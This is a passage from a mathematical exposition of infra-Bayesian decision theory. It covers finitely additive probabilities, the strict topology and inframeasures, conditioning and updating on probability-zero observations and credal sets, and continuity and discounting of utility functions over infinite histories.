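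On the natural numbers, the additional functionals come from *finitely additive* probabilities, which are additive over finitely many disjoint events but not necessarily over infinitely many. The lim inf of f is the smallest expectation of f under any finitely additive probability that gives each number probability zero. Changing finitely many values of f does not change its expectation under such a probability, so the expectation is at least lim inf f. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, some such probability attains this bound.

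*Representation of increasing convex functionals with countably additive measures* (Cheridito, Kupper and Tangpi, 2015) shows how such probabilities arise when one looks for a best case. Let f(n) = 1 − 1/n for n = 1, 2, 3, …. No ordinary distribution gives f an expectation of 1, but some finitely additive probability P does. For any n, let p be the probability that P gives to the numbers from 1 to n. Since f is at most f(n) on these numbers and at most 1 elsewhere, 1 ≤ p·f(n) + (1 − p). But f(n) < 1, so p = 0.

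For a general Polish space X, Delbaen (2022), in *Convex Increasing Functionals on C_b(X) Spaces*, describes the dual using measures on the Stone–Čech compactification of X. This is a compact space that contains X and to which every bounded continuous function on X extends continuously. When X is the natural numbers, the lim inf is the worst case over the points that the compactification adds.

One could accept finitely additive beliefs instead of excluding them. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, allow both priors and randomized decisions to be finitely additive. They prove that every decision problem whose losses are bounded below then has a minimax rule, without any topological assumptions. In one example, a forecaster announces probabilities p and 1 − p for an event and its complement. The loss is the squared error plus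 a penalty for each forecast on the wrong side of ½. As p approaches ½ from below, the loss approaches 1.5 if the event occurs and 0.5 if it does not, but at p = ½ it is 1 in both cases. A finitely additive randomized forecast can have losses of exactly 1.5 and 0.5, which no ordinary one can, by giving probability 1 to every open interval (½ − ε, ½).

Finitely additive beliefs cause a serious problem for an agent that learns by conditioning. If its belief gives every number on the counter probability zero, Bayes' formula gives 0/0 whatever number it sees. Under an ordinary distribution on the natural numbers, the agent almost surely sees a number that had positive probability. The order of integration also matters more for finitely additive expectations, as Schervish and colleagues point out.

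### The strict topology

Diffractor kept countable additivity and changed the topology on utility functions. A sequence fₙ in C_b(X) *converges strictly* to f if it converges uniformly on every compact set and the norms ‖fₙ‖ have a common bound. The compact sets of natural numbers are the finite ones, so the functions that are 0 up to n and 1 afterwards converge strictly to 0. Each of these functions has lim inf 1, but their limit has lim inf 0, so the lim inf is not continuous under strict convergence. It is continuous in the norm, where these functions stay at distance 1 from 0 and so do not converge to it.

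Strict convergence is exactly what makes expectations converge when beliefs and utility functions vary together. If μₙ converges weakly to μ and fₙ converges strictly to f, then μₙ(fₙ) converges to μ(f). Both parts of the definition are necessary:

- Without a common bound, let fₙ be n at the number n and 0 elsewhere, and let μₙ give probability 1/n to the number n and the rest to 0. The functions converge to 0 on every finite set, but μₙ(fₙ) = 1 for every n.
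- Without uniform convergence on compact sets, let fₙ be an ever narrower spike of height 1 at the point 1/n of the interval [0,1]. The spikes converge to 0 at every point, but their expectations under the point masses at 1/n are all 1.

The *strict topology* is the finest locally convex topology that agrees, on every norm-bounded set of functions, with the topology of uniform convergence on compact sets. Nendel (2022), in *Lower semicontinuity of monotone functionals in the mixed topology on C_b*, calls it the "mixed topology" and notes that its dual is exactly the set of finite countably additive signed measures. So if the region below the graph of h is closed in this topology, the Hahn–Banach theorem gives hyperplanes whose slopes are measures. When X is compact, the strict topology is the norm topology, so the original duality needs no repair.

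The strict topology is not metrizable when X is noncompact. Diffractor therefore suspected that a functional might preserve the limits of all strictly convergent sequences without being continuous. Nendel proves that this cannot happen for monotone functionals, and every functional in the theory is monotone.

### Continuity from above and from below

For a monotone functional h, strict continuity splits into two halves. It is *continuous from above* if h(fₙ) converges to h(f) whenever the functions fₙ decrease pointwise to f, and *continuous from below* if the same holds for functions that increase to f. (Diffractor uses more general versions from domain theory, called Antiscott- and Scott-continuity.) For a linear functional the two are equivalent, because one can replace each function by its negative. For concave functionals they differ:

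| Functional on the natural numbers | From above | From below | What represents it |
|---|---|---|---|
| smallest of f(0), …, f(9) | yes | yes | distributions on 0, …, 9 |
| inf f | yes | no | all distributions |
| lim inf f | no | no | only finitely additive probabilities |

A set of a-measures can represent a concave, monotone functional h exactly when h is continuous from above. Continuity from above is necessary because if fₙ decreases to f, then m(fₙ) + b converges to m(f) + b for every pair (m, b) in the set, so the limit of h(fₙ) is at most m(f) + b. This holds for every pair, so the limit is at most h(f), and by monotonicity it can't be less.

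Delbaen and Nendel each prove that the condition is also sufficient. They work on measures of financial risk, which are convex rather than concave, so one has to replace h(f) by −h(−f). Delbaen embeds X in a compact metric space K so that the added points, those of K outside X, form a countable union of compact sets. The classical duality holds on K, but its measures may give mass to the added points. Continuity from above implies that, for each of these compact sets and every ε > 0, the pairs that give it mass below ε are dense among all pairs. By the Baire category theorem, the pairs that give zero mass to the whole set of added points are also dense, so they determine the worst case. For the lim inf, one can take K to be the natural numbers with a point "infinity". The point mass at infinity represents the functional on K, and every pair gives mass to that point.

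Continuity from below is the stronger half. If gₙ decreases to 0, then by concavity

0 ≤ h(f + gₙ) − h(f) ≤ h(f) − h(f − gₙ).

When h is continuous from below, the right-hand side tends to zero, so h is also continuous from above. Delbaen gives this argument for convex functionals.

Diffractor's repaired definition requires both halves, which excludes some reasonable beliefs. If an agent knows nothing about the counter, it assigns each function f the value inf f. Functions that are 1 up to n and 0 afterwards increase to the constant 1 as n grows, but each has value 0 while the constant has value 1, so this assignment is not continuous from below. The definition still allows total ignorance about a compact space, such as the space of histories of the on/off lamp.

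The repair also requires continuous utility functions. Nendel explains that on the space of all bounded measurable functions, continuity from above no longer guarantees a representation. Continuity from below does, but it also requires a single reference measure whose null events never affect the value. This excludes an agent that considers every exact meter reading between 0 and 1 possible and takes the worst case, since no finite measure gives positive mass to every such reading.

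### The equivalence theorem

Suppose h is a concave, monotone, 1-Lipschitz functional on C_b(X) with h(0) ≥ 0. Diffractor's theorem states that the following conditions are equivalent:

1. h is continuous in the strict topology.
2. A set of a-measures represents h, and h(fₙ) converges to h(f) whenever fₙ converges strictly to f.
3. A set of a-measures represents h, and h is continuous from below.
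4. A set of a-measures represents h, and for every number β, the measures in its minimal points with b ≤ β lie in a compact set.
5. h has *compact almost-supports*: for every ε > 0 and c > 0 there is a compact set K such that |h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε whenever f and g agree on K and have norms of at most c.

An *inframeasure* is a functional that satisfies these conditions, and an infradistribution is a normalized inframeasure. The results of Nendel and Delbaen together cover all five conditions, so this theorem does not depend on Diffractor's proof.

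Delbaen's argument shows why continuity from below makes the representing set nearly compact. If the measures with b ≤ β were not tight, there would be a δ > 0, functions gₙ decreasing to 0, and pairs (mₙ, bₙ) in the set with bₙ ≤ β and mₙ(gₙ) ≥ δ. For large enough k, we would then have h(−k·gₙ) ≤ β − kδ < −1 for every n. But the functions −k·gₙ increase to 0, so by continuity from below h(−k·gₙ) must converge to h(0) ≥ 0, which is a contradiction. The argument requires utilities that can be arbitrarily negative, so it does not apply when utilities must lie between 0 and 1. According to Diffractor, some of the equivalences fail in that version, although conditions 1 and 3 remain equivalent.

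The almost-support in the original definition had to work for functions of every size: |h(f) − h(g)| had to be at most ε‖f − g‖ whenever f and g agreed on K. This condition excludes lim inf and, with the others, implies continuity from above. The original duality theorem is therefore true even though its proof was wrong. But the condition is stricter than necessary. Consider

h(f) = inf { f(n) + n : n = 0, 1, 2, … },

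under which the adversary can choose any number n but must pay the agent n. If ‖f‖ ≤ c, choosing 0 leaves the agent with at most c, while any n > 2c leaves it with more than c. Only the numbers up to 2c therefore matter, and h is an inframeasure. No finite set K satisfies the original condition for small ε, however. If g is −M at some n outside K and 0 elsewhere, then h(g) = n − M for M > n, so h(0) − h(g) = M − n, which is almost all of ‖g‖ when M is large.

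### The space of inframeasures

The same example explains a correction to the metric. Diffractor had first defined the distance between two functionals h and h′ as the supremum over f of

|h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip(f), ‖f‖),

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant of f. *LBIT Proofs 6* shows that this is equivalent, up to constant factors, to the Hausdorff distance between the corresponding sets of a-measures. The corrected metric replaces ‖f‖ by ‖f‖², though any power above 1 would do.

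Let h_N be the version of the example in which the adversary can choose only numbers up to N. For any given f, h_N(f) = h(f) once N ≥ 2‖f‖, so h_N should converge to h. But if distinct numbers are at distance 1, the function that is −M at N + 1 and 0 elsewhere gives a ratio of (M − N − 1)/M in the original metric. This ratio approaches 1 as M grows, so the distance between h_N and h is at least 1 for every N. In the corrected metric, only functions with ‖f‖ > N/2 contribute, and for these |h_N(f) − h(f)| is at most 2‖f‖, so the distance is at most 4/N for N ≥ 2.

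In the corrected metric, hₙ converges to h exactly when hₙ(fₙ) converges to h(f) for every sequence fₙ that converges strictly to f. Equivalently, hₙ converges to h uniformly on every strictly compact set of utility functions. Diffractor adds one more point to the space, the functional that is +∞ everywhere, which corresponds to the empty set of a-measures. This allows an agent to combine contradictory hypotheses, such as "the counter shows 3" and "the counter shows 4". A sequence hₙ converges to this point when hₙ(0) tends to infinity.

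The infra-Bayesian version of Prokhorov's theorem concerns sets of inframeasures for which h(0) has a common upper bound. Such a set is compact exactly when it is closed and, for every ε and c, a single compact set is an almost-support for all its members. For probability distributions, having a shared almost-support is equivalent to tightness. The functionals h_N and their limit h form a compact set, because the numbers up to 2c are an almost-support for all of them. The beliefs "the counter shows k", for k = 0, 1, 2, …, have no shared almost-support, because their mass escapes to infinity.

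Diffractor also states that the space of inframeasures on a Polish space X is Polish, and compact if X is compact. Diffractor put the proofs of all these results at 115 pages and offered them on request instead of publishing them. The independent work covers less of these results than of the equivalence theorem. Nendel shows that a family of functionals has shared almost-supports exactly when its members are continuous from below at a common rate, but does not study the space of functionals or its metric. The characterization of convergence, the Polish property and the infra-Bayesian Prokhorov theorem therefore depend on the unpublished proofs.

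For utilities between 0 and 1, Diffractor could not determine whether the space of inframeasures is Polish, because the argument that the limit of a Cauchy sequence is again an inframeasure does not carry over. The space is Polish if it is restricted to inframeasures whose minimal points all satisfy m(X) + b = 1. The proof of the infra-Bayesian Prokhorov theorem does not carry over either. Neither gap affects an agent with finitely many actions and observations, because its histories form a compact space. For compact X, Diffractor states that both versions of the space of inframeasures are compact and Polish.

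## Conditioning and updating, including on events of probability zero

After a finite history w, an agent with belief μ usually updates to the conditional belief given C(w). It discards the part of μ outside C(w) and divides the rest by μ(C(w)) so that the total is 1 again.

The first step is continuous in the weak topology. Since C(w) is clopen, multiplying a continuous function f by the indicator of C(w) gives a continuous function, so its expectation converges whenever beliefs converge weakly. The second step is continuous where p = μ(C(w)) is positive, but it magnifies errors. If f takes values between 0 and 1, and two beliefs differ by at most δ both in the probability of C(w) and in the expectation of f restricted to C(w), their conditional expectations of f can differ by up to 2δ/p. Under "always L" at the lever box, each possible history of length 10 has probability 1/1,024, so the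 factor 2/p is about 2,000.

Conditioning is not continuous at p = 0. Suppose the agent always pulls L. Let μₙ be the belief that with probability 1/n the lamp lights at every step, and otherwise it never lights. Let νₙ be the same, except that with probability 1/n the lamp lights at step 0 only. Both sequences converge to the belief that the lamp never lights. But conditioning on the lamp lighting at step 0 turns μₙ into the belief that it lights at every step, and νₙ into the belief that it never lights again, so no choice of conditional belief at the limit makes conditioning continuous.

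An agent can compare its options after w without dividing by p, because dividing every expected utility by the same positive number doesn't change their order. If p = 0, all the undivided expectations are zero, and the belief gives the agent no reason to prefer any option.

### Environments as conditional rules

If the agent's policy gives an action probability zero, the agent can still use the environment to predict the action's result, because the environment has a rule for every finite history and action.

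The same device covers impossible observations. In an environment where L always lights the lamp, the rule must still specify what follows "L, dark", for example that the lamp has broken. Two environments that differ only after "L, dark" produce the same belief under every policy. The choice between them matters only if, contrary to both, the first pull of L can leave the lamp dark.

A Bayesian agent has a further problem if every environment in its prior gives the observations probability zero, because the posterior weights are then 0/0. If there are only finitely many possible observations at each step, the agent can prevent this by giving 1% of its prior to an environment in which they are all equally likely at every step, so that every finite sequence of observations has positive probability. No prior does this for real-valued observations, since only countably many values can have positive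 probability.

### Exact readings

Suppose the agent has the brightness meter, and let P be the joint distribution of its first reading r and the rest of the history. A *regular conditional probability* is a Markov kernel κ that assigns to each reading r a distribution κ(r, ·) over the rest of the history, such that

P(reading in S, rest in E) = ∫_S κ(r, E) dP(r)

for all measurable sets S and E, where the integral averages over the distribution of the reading.

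For a single event E, the Radon–Nikodym theorem gives a suitable function κ(·, E), which is unique except on a set of readings with probability zero. The difficulty is to choose these functions for all events together so that κ(r, ·) is countably additive. Each additivity condition may fail on its own null set of readings, and the union of uncountably many null sets can contain every reading.

If the rest of the history comes from the on/off lamp, we only need to check the cylinder sets. There are countably many, each with one consistency condition that fails only on a null set of readings, so the exceptional readings, where at least one condition fails, also form a null set. For any other reading, Carathéodory's theorem extends the probabilities of cylinder sets to a distribution. For the exceptional readings, we can use any fixed distribution. Kuratowski's isomorphism theorem extends the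 construction to every uncountable standard Borel space.

The kernel's value at a single reading of probability zero is arbitrary. In the earlier example with densities 2x and 2(1−x), the first hypothesis has posterior weight x after a reading of x. A kernel that gives it weight 0 at the reading 0.8, and weight x elsewhere, also satisfies the definition. Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, use continuity, a topological condition, to rule out such choices. If two versions of the kernel are continuous at a reading, and every interval around it has positive probability, the versions agree there. Otherwise they would differ throughout some interval of positive probability, which two versions cannot do.

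Sometimes no version of the conditional probability is continuous. In an example from Ackerman and colleagues, a fair coin toss determines how the reading is generated. On tails, the reading is uniform on [0,1]. On heads, it is drawn from a fixed list of rational numbers r₀, r₁, r₂, …, with probability 1/2^(k+1) for rₖ. An exact reading determines the result of the toss with probability 1, since it is rational on heads and almost surely irrational on tails. But every interval in [0,1] contains both listed rationals and irrationals, so every version of the conditional probability is discontinuous everywhere, and the rule cannot be applied to readings of finite precision.

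Even when the conditional distribution has a continuous version, it does not depend continuously on the joint distribution. Ackerman and colleagues take a joint distribution of two numbers in [0,1] and a value x for the first. They approximate the joint distribution by one with finitely many possible outcomes, none of which has x as its first number. They then mix in an arbitrarily small probability that the first number is exactly x and the second has some distribution α. Conditioning on x gives α, whatever α they chose. So an approximation of the joint distribution in the weak topology, however accurate, does not constrain the conditional distribution at an exact value.

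### What a program can compute

A conditional distribution can be continuous even though no program can compute it. Ackerman and colleagues prove this with a reading x that encodes the halting problem, the problem of deciding which programs eventually stop. They draw a number n with probability (4/5)·5^(−n), which selects the n-th program on a list. Then they generate the binary digits of x by flipping fair coins, except that if program n halts at step k, digit k is 0 with probability 2/3. Sampling x is easy, because each digit requires running the program for only finitely many steps.

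The posterior distribution of n given x is another matter. By Bayes' rule, its denominator is a constant multiple of

a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + …,

where aₙ is 3 if program n never halts, and 2 or 4 if it halts. A program that computed the posterior could recover these digits one by one and so solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Yet the posterior is continuous on a set of readings with probability 1.

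An agent with finitely many actions and observations avoids this obstacle, because in a computable environment the conditional probability of an observation after a finite history of positive probability is a ratio of two computable numbers. For real-valued readings, the obstacle comes from treating the sensor as perfectly precise. Ackerman and colleagues show that if the sensor adds independent noise with a bounded, computable and sufficiently smooth density, the conditional distribution given the noisy reading is computable, even when the conditional distribution given the exact quantity is not.

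### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Suppose the agent thinks that levers L and R light the lamp with unknown probabilities p and q, independent and uniform on [0,1]. It then assumes that the two levers are equally good. If it conditions on p − q = 0, the common probability is still uniform, and the next pull has a 1/2 chance of lighting the lamp. If it conditions on p/q = 1, the common probability has density 2p, and the chance is 2/3. The two conditions describe the same event, apart from the single point p = q = 0.

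The difference comes from how each condition is approximated. The pairs with |p − q| < ε form a strip of nearly constant width around the diagonal of the square. The pairs with |p/q − 1| < ε form a wedge whose width is proportional to q, so large values get more weight.

The classic example is a random point on a globe. If its latitude is found to be 0, the point is uniformly distributed along the equator. But if its longitude is learned instead, the point is more likely to be near the equator than near a pole: half of the probability lies within 30 degrees of the equator, whereas a uniform distribution would put a third there. Rotating the globe can carry the equator to a circle through the poles, so the circle alone does not determine the conditional distribution. Kolmogorov concluded that conditioning on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero is inadmissible, according to *The origins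 and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018). Émile Borel, who had discussed the example before him, wanted the measurement specified concretely enough to give events of positive probability.

*A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms* (2026) argues that Bayes' rule escapes the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox because it conditions on the value of a random variable, not on an event alone. In *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025) in effect reply that someone who knows only the event still has to choose the variable. In their example, the event is that two independent standard normal variables are equal. Conditioning on their difference being 0 gives a density for their common value that is highest at 0, while conditioning on their ratio being 1 gives a density that vanishes there.

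Trésor and Lukashchuk's remedy is to add a metric to the model. They multiply the prior density at each point by exp(−a·d²), where d is the distance from the point to the event, rescale, and let a tend to infinity. When the limit exists, it is unique for the given metric. The usual distance in the plane gives the same answer as conditioning on the difference. Another metric with the same open sets gives the same answer as conditioning on the ratio, so the topology alone does not determine the result. They also report a controlled experiment in which ignoring the known geometry of the measurement gave miscalibrated posteriors.

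An agent that learns only from its sensors conditions on the random variable that its sensors report. At any finite precision, a device that displays p − q and one that displays p/q would show "equal" for different sets of pairs, so their users should end up with different beliefs. The paradox remains for a modeller who imposes an exact equality that nobody has observed.

### Updating a set of distributions

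With a credal set, the agent faces a choice even when every member gives the observation positive probability. Let an experiment have outcomes x, y and z, and let the credal set consist of all mixtures of

μ₁ = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and μ₂ = (0.1, 0.1, 0.8).

The agent learns that z did not happen. It can now choose either a sure payoff of 0.6 or a bet that pays 1 if the outcome is x and 0 if it is y.

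One approach, sometimes called full Bayesian updating, conditions every measure in the set. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* derives it from axioms about preferences. The conditional probability of x is 0.75 under μ₁ and 0.5 under μ₂, so the bet's worst-case value is 0.5 and the agent takes the sure 0.6.

Before the experiment, the agent would have compared complete plans, including the utility g(z) it gets if z happens. If g(z) = 0, the bet is worth 0.6 under μ₁ and 0.1 under μ₂, while the sure payoff is worth 0.48 and 0.12. The worst cases are 0.10 for the bet and 0.12 for the sure payoff, so the agent would plan to take the sure payoff. If g(z) = 1, z adds 0.2 under μ₁ and 0.8 under μ₂. The worst cases are now 0.80 for the bet and 0.68 for the sure payoff, so the agent would plan to bet.

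An agent that conditions each member of its credal set abandons its plan in the second case. No rule that depends only on the credal set and the observed event can avoid this problem, since it gives the same result for both values of g(z), while the best plan changes. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* defines the *maximum-likelihood* rule and derives it from axioms. This rule keeps only the members that gave the observation the highest probability. Here an agent using it keeps μ₁ and takes the bet, which is right for g(z) = 1 and wrong for g(z) = 0.

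*Updating confidence in beliefs* (Hill, 2022) develops a framework that has both rules as special cases. In this framework, the agent retains the conditional beliefs it is more confident in. The framework also avoids a difficulty both rules have with complete ignorance. If the credal set contains every distribution, either rule leaves the agent with every distribution on the observed event, so it never learns anything.

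### The infra-Bayesian update

The infra-Bayesian rule takes g as an input. Let h be the functional that gives each utility function its worst-case expectation. Let L be the *likelihood*, a continuous function that gives the probability of the observation at each point of the space, and let g be the utility the agent gets if the observation does not occur. The updated value of a utility function f is

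(h|g,L)(f) = [h(Lf + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g)] / [h(L + (1−L)g) − h((1−L)g)].

The function Lf + (1−L)g describes a complete plan, with f on the observed branch and g off it. The subtraction and the division normalize the result. In the example, L is 1 at x and y and 0 at z. The denominator is 0.2 if g(z) = 0, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if g(z) = 1.

| Method | Bet on x | Sure 0.6 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition each member | 0.50 | 0.60 | sure payoff |
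| Prior plan, g(z) = 0 | 0.10 | 0.12 | sure payoff |
| Infra-Bayesian update, g(z) = 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | sure payoff |
| Prior plan, g(z) = 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | bet |
| Infra-Bayesian update, g(z) = 1 | 0.75 | 0.60 | bet |

For any fixed g and L, the formula subtracts a constant from the plan's prior value and divides by a positive constant, and neither constant depends on f. The update therefore ranks the options on the branch in the same order as the prior ranked the corresponding plans. This is *dynamic consistency*, the first property Diffractor required of an update rule. It holds only if g is the utility the agent would have received off the branch, so the agent has to keep track of what its policy would have done there.

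For a single distribution μ, the contributions of g cancel and the formula becomes μ(Lf)/μ(L), which is Bayes' rule. For a credal set they don't cancel, because g affects which member is worst. When g(z) = 0, the worst member for both options is μ₂, which makes z likely, and when g(z) = 1, it is μ₁. The choice between the bet and the sure payoff switches at g(z) = 19/30, or about 0.63.

If g is 1 everywhere and the observation is an event E, the highest updated probability of an event A is the highest prior probability of "A and E" divided by the highest prior probability of E. This is the *Dempster–Shafer rule*, which predates infra-Bayesianism. Gilboa and Schmeidler show that this rule agrees with the maximum-likelihood rule for agents whose preferences can be represented both by non-additive probabilities and by sets of priors.

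The update multiplies the measure m in each a-measure (m, b) by L and adds m((1−L)g), the expected utility off the branch, to b. It then subtracts h((1−L)g) from b and divides both parts by the denominator. For g(z) = 1, μ₁ becomes a distribution with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25 for x and y, with b = 0, and μ₂ becomes a measure with mass 0.125 at each of x and y, with b = 0.75. An ordinary credal set contains only probability distributions, so it cannot include the second pair, and updating therefore takes the agent outside the class of credal sets.

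The smaller mass reflects the lower probability that μ₂ assigned to the observation. Conditioning each member separately rescales both to mass 1 and loses this information. *Bayesian Inference Using Intervals of Measures* (DeRobertis and Hartigan, 1981) had already used measures that need not have total mass 1. It proved a version of Bayes' theorem for updating an interval of prior measures to an interval of posterior measures.

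Updating twice with the same g, on likelihoods L and then L′, gives the same result as updating once on their product, because

L·(L′f + (1−L′)g) + (1−L)g = LL′f + (1−LL′)g.

The agent can therefore update after each observation or once on the whole finite history.

Dynamic consistency requires the agent to keep the bet after the observation, even though the bet is then worth only 0.5 if μ₂ is correct. The payoff at z that made up for this in the plan is no longer available, so an agent that cares only about what can still happen has a reason to switch to the sure 0.6. If it does so predictably, however, its guarantee at the start is 0.68 instead of 0.80. The infra-Bayesian rule uses the earlier evaluation, and the mathematics alone does not show that this is the right one.

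### Why the likelihood is continuous

An infradistribution assigns values only to continuous functions, so the combined function Lf + (1−L)g has to be continuous. For a finite history at the lever box, L is the indicator of a clopen set, so the combined function is automatically continuous. For the event "the reading is above 0.5", L would be discontinuous, and the combined function usually would be too.

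The restriction follows from treating a set of distributions and its closure as the same hypothesis. For example, suppose a set contains every distribution that gives a reading above 0.5 with probability 1. Its closure also contains the point mass at 0.5, which lowers the worst-case probability of "above 0.5" from 1 to 0. An update on that event would therefore depend on which of the two sets was used to describe the same infradistribution.

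A continuous L can represent an imprecise detector, such as one that signals "bright" with a probability that rises linearly from 0 at brightness 0.49 to 1 at 0.51. We can derive the rule for such an L by adding to each point of the space a second coordinate that is 1 if the detector signals and 0 if it doesn't. The set where this coordinate is 1 is clopen, and updating on it gives the rule.

Sharp events also cause no problem when E is closed and g is 1 everywhere. The function that equals f on E and 1 outside it may be discontinuous, but it is the limit of an increasing sequence of continuous functions. On a compact space, the worst-case expectations of those functions converge to the worst-case expectation of the limit. The agent can then update on an event such as "the reading is at least 0.5", provided that the denominator is positive.

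A very fine detector makes each signal improbable, whatever the truth is. Suppose L is a constant c times a fixed function, and g does not depend on c. As c tends to zero, the combined function approaches g. If a single member μ of the credal set gives g its lowest expectation, μ determines every worst case in the limit. If μ also gives the fixed function a positive expectation, the update converges to Bayes' rule applied to μ alone. After an almost impossible observation, an infra-Bayesian agent then behaves like a Bayesian with belief μ, which depends on g, the stakes if the observation had not occurred.

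### When nothing is at stake

The update fails when its denominator is zero, that is, when

h(L + (1−L)g) = h((1−L)g).

The agent's guarantee is then the same whether it gets utility 1 or utility 0 on the observed branch. With a single distribution, this happens only if the observation has probability zero, but with a credal set it can happen even when some members assign the observation high probability.

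If μ₂ in the example is instead (0, 0, 1), which makes z certain, and g(z) = 0, then the worst case of every plan is 0. When the agent learns that z did not happen, the denominator in the infra-Bayesian rule is 0, although μ₁ gave this event probability 0.8. The rule then does not rank the plans. If the agent instead conditioned every member that gives the event positive probability, only the conditional version of μ₁ would remain, and the agent would take the bet, worth 0.75. Taking the bet is still compatible with dynamic consistency, because all the plans were tied and the agent could use conditioning to break the tie.

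If two infradistributions are at most δ apart and the update of the first has denominator D, their updates can differ by up to 4δ/D. As with ordinary conditioning, small errors in the prior can therefore become large errors in the update when D is close to zero.

A prior over several hypotheses gives some protection. Suppose the agent gives weight wᵢ to the hypothesis with functional hᵢ, so that h is the weighted sum of the hᵢ. Let Dᵢ be the denominator for hᵢ. When every Dᵢ is positive, the numerators and denominators add up to

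(h|g,L)(f) = Σ wᵢDᵢ · (hᵢ|g,L)(f) / Σ wᵢDᵢ.

This has the form of Bayes' rule, with Dᵢ in place of the probability of the observation. If Dᵢ = 0, monotonicity makes the numerator for hᵢ zero too, whatever f is, so hᵢ contributes nothing and the other hypotheses determine the update. For example, suppose the agent gives equal weight to the original credal set and to the one containing (0, 0, 1), with g(z) = 0. The second hypothesis contributes nothing, so the updated values are 0.5 for the bet and 0.6 for the sure payoff, as with the original set alone. The update fails only if every hypothesis with positive weight has Dᵢ = 0.

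A hypothesis that drops out may still be true. If g(z) were 1, the set containing (0, 0, 1) would have a denominator of 0.8 and keep its weight. Dᵢ measures how much the agent's behavior on the branch can affect its guarantee under a hypothesis, and this depends on both g and how likely the observation was.

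## Utility functions over infinite histories: continuity, discounting and measurability

The infra-Bayesian update accepts only continuous utility functions. Discounted rewards always satisfy this condition, but many goals people state in ordinary words do not.

### Discounted sums of rewards

Suppose the agent receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1 at each step t, which may depend on everything up to and including that step. Its normalized discounted utility is

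U(h) = (1 − γ) · (r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …).

As with the light at the lever box, two histories that first differ at step t have utilities at most γ^t apart, because the steps from t onward have a total weight of γ^t. So U has Lipschitz constant 1 whatever the rewards are, and U's expected values under two beliefs differ by at most the KR distance between those beliefs. Without the factor 1 − γ, the Lipschitz constant could be as large as 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

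Continuity does not require exponential discounting. For example, if step t has weight 1/((t+1)(t+2)), the weights sum to 1 and the steps from t onward have total weight 1/(t+1), so the utility is continuous. But 1/(t+1) shrinks more slowly than any γ^t, so the utility need not be Lipschitz for any γ. An agent with these weights is also much more patient than one with γ = 0.9, since it takes the first 999,999 steps to cover all but a millionth of the total weight, compared with 132 steps for γ = 0.9. For any weights w₀, w₁, … that sum to 1, the expected utilities under two beliefs differ by at most w₀·TV₁ + w₁·TV₂ + …, because rₜ depends only on the first t + 1 steps. With exponential weights, this sum is the KR distance.

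### Four goals

In *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023) consider a monitor that watches a history one step at a time and checks claims about its value. A function is *safe* if the monitor can refute every false claim of the form "the value is at least v" in finite time, and *co-safe* if it can do so for every false claim of the form "the value is at most v". For real-valued utilities, safe means upper semicontinuous and co-safe means lower semicontinuous. Boker and colleagues prove that the functions with both properties are exactly the uniformly continuous ones, which they call "discounting".

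| Goal at the lever box | Utility function | What a finite beginning can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted light | continuous | the utility to within γ^n |
| The lamp never goes dark | upper semicontinuous (closed set) | failure, but never success |
| The lamp lights some day | lower semicontinuous (open set) | success, but never failure |
| Long-run share of lit steps | measurable, discontinuous at every history | nothing |

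According to *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023), a utility function is upper semicontinuous exactly when, for every history, the best utility still attainable after the first n steps converges to the utility of that history as n grows. "The lamp lights some day" fails this test at the history in which the lamp never lights, because success remains possible after every step.

The long-run share of lit steps is neither upper nor lower semicontinuous, because every share from 0 to 1 is still attainable after any finite beginning. The share may not even have a limit. If each lit or dark run is twice as long as the one before, the share keeps oscillating between about one third and two thirds. One therefore has to use the lower or the upper limit. Both are measurable, because the share over the first n steps is a continuous function of the history, and lower and upper limits of sequences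 of measurable functions are measurable. Expected utility is then well defined, although it can jump when beliefs converge weakly.

Measurability is a weak requirement, but some utility functions fail it. Using the axiom of choice, we can call some sets of time steps "large" so that exactly one of any set and its complement is large, no finite set is large, the intersection of any two large sets is large, and any set containing a large set is large. Let the utility u be 1 if the set of steps at which the lamp is lit is large, and 0 otherwise. Suppose u were measurable and the lamp were lit independently with probability 0.5 at each step. Exchanging light and dark would turn u into 1 − u without changing the probabilities, so the expected utility would be 0.5. But changing finitely many steps never changes u, so by Kolmogorov's zero–one law u would equal 1 with probability 0 or 1, and the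 expected utility would be 0 or 1. This contradiction shows that u is not measurable, so the agent's expected utility is undefined.

### The button

The lever box that pays n/(n+1) for first pulling R at step n left the agent without an optimal policy, and randomizing does not help. In an equivalent version, pressing a button at step n = 1, 2, 3, … pays 1 − 1/n, and never pressing it pays 0. A policy that presses at step n with probability pₙ has expected utility

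p₁·(1 − 1/1) + p₂·(1 − 1/2) + p₃·(1 − 1/3) + …,

which is some number v below 1. Pressing at any fixed step later than 1/(1 − v) is better. Every policy can therefore be improved, including the randomized ones, and none is optimal. The agent can still get within ε of 1 by pressing at a step later than 1/ε.

The utility function is discontinuous only where the agent never presses, because there it drops to 0 from values close to 1. Upper semicontinuity rules out such a drop and guarantees that an optimal policy exists in a known environment with finitely many actions and observations. If never pressing gave a utility of 1 instead, the utility function would be continuous, and waiting forever would be optimal.

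Discounting also restores an optimal policy. If pressing at step n is worth γ^n · (1 − 1/n), waiting from step n to step n + 1 increases the discounted payoff exactly when n < 1/√(1 − γ). The agent presses at step 4 for γ = 0.9, and is indifferent between steps 10 and 11 for γ = 0.99. As γ tends to 1, the undiscounted payoffs of these optimal policies approach the supremum over all policies, but the policies themselves converge to "never press", which has the lowest undiscounted payoff.

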